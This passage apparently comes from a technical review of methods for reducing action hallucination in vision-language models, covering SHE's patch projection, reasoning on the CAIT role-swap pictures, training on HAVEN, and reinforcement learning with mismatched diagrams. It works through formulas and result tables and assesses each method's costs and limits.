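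Wang and colleagues' test with noisy photographs also counts against their reading. Heavy noise lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy on yes-or-no questions without object names from 79.2 to 66.6 percent. If noise had left the scores unchanged in 93 percent of cases, accuracy could have fallen by no more than 7 points, but it fell by 12.6. The two experiments may have used different noise and questions, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the model's answers evidently depended on the photograph more often than the 18,600 unchanged samples suggest. A direct check would compare the scores for clear and noisy photographs before applying the cut-off.

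### Removing one suspected action

Contrastive decoding adjusts every word of an answer. SHE, the method in *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (You, Yao and colleagues, 2025), instead checks a model's description of a series of images for particular actions that the images don't support. In one of the paper's examples, a model describes someone washing a white bowl, but the bowl is only standing on a table.

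SHE compares the model's internal representation of the words for an action with its representation of every patch in every image. It measures cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. SHE uses the highest similarity as the action's confidence score and treats actions with low scores as hallucinated.

This check may be too lenient for actions that an object suggests. It needs only one well-matching patch to support an action, and a patch showing the bowl might match "washing a white bowl" fairly well. An action such as putting something down also depends on a change between images, which no single patch shows.

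To correct the description, SHE changes the representations of the image patches. If v represents a patch and b the suspected action, the corrected version is

v′ = v − α(v · b / ‖b‖²)b

If v = (3, 4), b = (1, 0) and α = 1, the result is (0, 4). This orthogonal projection removes the part of v that points towards "washing" and leaves the rest unchanged. SHE then continues with the corrected patches in place of the originals.

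In practice, SHE goes further than a projection. It multiplies a base strength by (1 − confidence) to get α, and You and colleagues set the base strength between 4 and 5. With a base of 4.5 and a confidence of 0.5, α is 2.25 and the patch becomes (−3.75, 4), which points away from "washing". At this base strength, the correction overshoots whenever the confidence is below about 0.78. That may be why they found that descriptions became uninformative when the base strength was too high.

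SHE also corrects the same patch in neighbouring images, because early mistakes can spread. When the researchers blurred or partly covered one tenth of a sequence, hallucinated actions increased most if that part was the first tenth.

The next table gives the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated action on Mementos, a collection of image sequences.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-Video |
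|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 43.3% | 45.5% | 47.8% |
| OPERA | 38.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% |
| SHE | 35.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

SHE did best with all three models, but the comparison has no row for the unmodified models, so it doesn't show how many errors SHE removed. An appendix table with the same title gives different figures, such as 38.8 percent instead of 35.9 for SHE with Qwen2.5-VL. Because SHE needs access to a model's internal numbers, outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems.

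### Reasoning before answering

The model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. On UCF101-AD, the test of actions that don't take place, this helped one model but not the others. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing vs. Believing*, found that it helped more on CAIT, a set of 400 AI-generated pictures that swap the usual roles, such as a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. The model has to choose between two sentences that differ only in who does what to whom. People chose correctly 94.8 percent of the time and took less than four seconds on average.

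| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Seconds, direct | Seconds, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.0% | 64.3% | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 32.8% | 60.3% | 0.6 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.0% | 53.5% | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 37.5% | 49.8% | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 37.3% | 48.5% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0% | 48.3% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.8% | 47.8% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
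| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 47.5% | 45.8% | 1.9 | 3.5 |

When they answered directly, most of these models scored well below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so they were choosing the ordinary sentence despite the picture. Reasoning raised the score of every model except LLaVA-NeXT, but five of the eight still scored slightly below 50 percent. They mostly stopped favouring the ordinary sentence but did not get much better at reading the picture. Four larger commercial models scored far higher, from 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 89.3 percent for Grok 4.3.

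Reasoning can also lead a model to discount what a picture shows. InternVL-3.5-8B, which reasons by default, was given a picture of a boy leading a parent by the hand. It described the boy as slightly ahead but reasoned that parents typically lead children, and answered that the parent was guiding the boy. For another picture, it correctly concluded in its reasoning that a girl was guiding her father on his bicycle, but then gave the opposite answer.

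About 36 percent of the pictures in CAIT, or 145, show only people. On these, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 29.7 percent when it answered directly, while a version trained to reason scored 64.8 percent. So the benefit of reasoning extends to human actions, but CAIT tests a different mistake from the one at the doorbell, because the action takes place in every picture and the model only has to say who performs it.

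The unusual sentence is always the correct one, and there are no ordinary pictures for comparison, so a model that always picked the odder sentence would score 100 percent. A longer prompt that told models to consider uncommon possibilities raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 64.3 to 75.0 percent, but this gain is hard to interpret because the prompt may simply have pushed the model toward the odder sentence.

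### Training a model to reason

In *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B to reason and tested it on HAVEN, their benchmark of 6,497 questions about videos. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 45.3 to 49.6 percent, and training it to reason raised its accuracy to 52.9 percent.

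The training had two stages. The model first learned from about 5,000 examples of written reasoning by QVQ, a model that reasons about still images. The researchers repeated each image to make a video in which nothing moves. They then used preference optimisation on about 3,000 answers in which people had corrected hallucinated steps, giving the corrected words more weight:

score = [Σ log p(unchanged words) + γ Σ log p(corrected words)] / (n + γm)

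Here n and m are the numbers of unchanged and corrected words, and p is the probability the model gives each word. If an answer has 40 unchanged and 10 corrected words and γ is 5, the corrected words make up 50/90, or 56 percent, of the total weight. With equal weights they would make up 20 percent.

Little of the improvement concerned expected actions that people don't perform. HAVEN groups its questions by the cause of the error and by whether they concern objects, scenes or events (including people's actions).

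| Questions about events | Number | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video conflicts with expectations | 1,763 | 49.9% | 53.4% |
| The question has no valid answer | 404 | 12.6% | 40.8% |

The trained model answered about 497 more questions correctly, but only about 62 of them were about events that conflict with expectations. Another 114 had no valid answer, so the model should say it doesn't know. Declining to answer such questions is useful, but it doesn't require perceiving the action more accurately. The reasoning examples could hardly have taught the model to follow movement, because their videos contained no movement.

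*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) raises a further doubt about whether training a model to reason teaches it to use images. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the right format and the right final answer. In some runs, they replaced every diagram with a blank image or the diagram from another problem. The table shows average accuracy on four visual mathematics tests.

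| | 3-billion version | 7-billion version |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Correct diagrams | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random diagrams | 42.5% | 54.2% |

The larger model learned about as much from the wrong diagrams as from the right ones. It had presumably become better at solving problems in words, which the reward did not separate from better use of the diagram. The trained model still needed the diagrams during the test, and replacing them with blank images cut its score from 53.5 to 30.7 percent.

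None of these problems involves people or their actions, so the results may not carry over to video. But they show that a higher score after such training doesn't prove better grounding. Researchers who train video models to reason could run the same check by giving one copy of the model mismatched videos.

### What these methods cost

Contrastive decoding scores each token for two versions of the input, which roughly doubles the computation. *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* runs the versions in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the computation. Reasoning can be much slower. On CAIT, it made Qwen3-VL-8B about nine times slower, and InternVL-3.5-8B took 107 seconds per picture. That delay might be acceptable for an evening summary, but a doorbell alert would often arrive after the visitor had left.

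Some methods also turn correct answers into wrong ones. After Kong and colleagues' adjustment, VideoChat2 answered both linked questions correctly for fewer videos. VCD made LLaVA-1.5 worse at choosing among four verbs. These methods therefore need testing on actions that do take place as well as on absent ones.

It is harder to notice when a method suppresses a justified use of context. In the doorbell example with a blurred picture, hands that looked empty lowered the probability of a delivery only from 60 to 52 percent, or to odds of 1.5 × (0.50/0.70) ≈ 1.07. Contrastive decoding with α = 1 counts the evidence from the hands twice, which gives odds of 1.5 × (0.50/0.70)² ≈ 0.77, or a probability of 43 percent. The model would then output that a delivery is unlikely, although it is still slightly more likely than not.

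The same adjustment would help a model that gives visible evidence too little weight. The right α therefore depends on how much the model underweights this evidence, and a value tuned on one model can overcorrect another.
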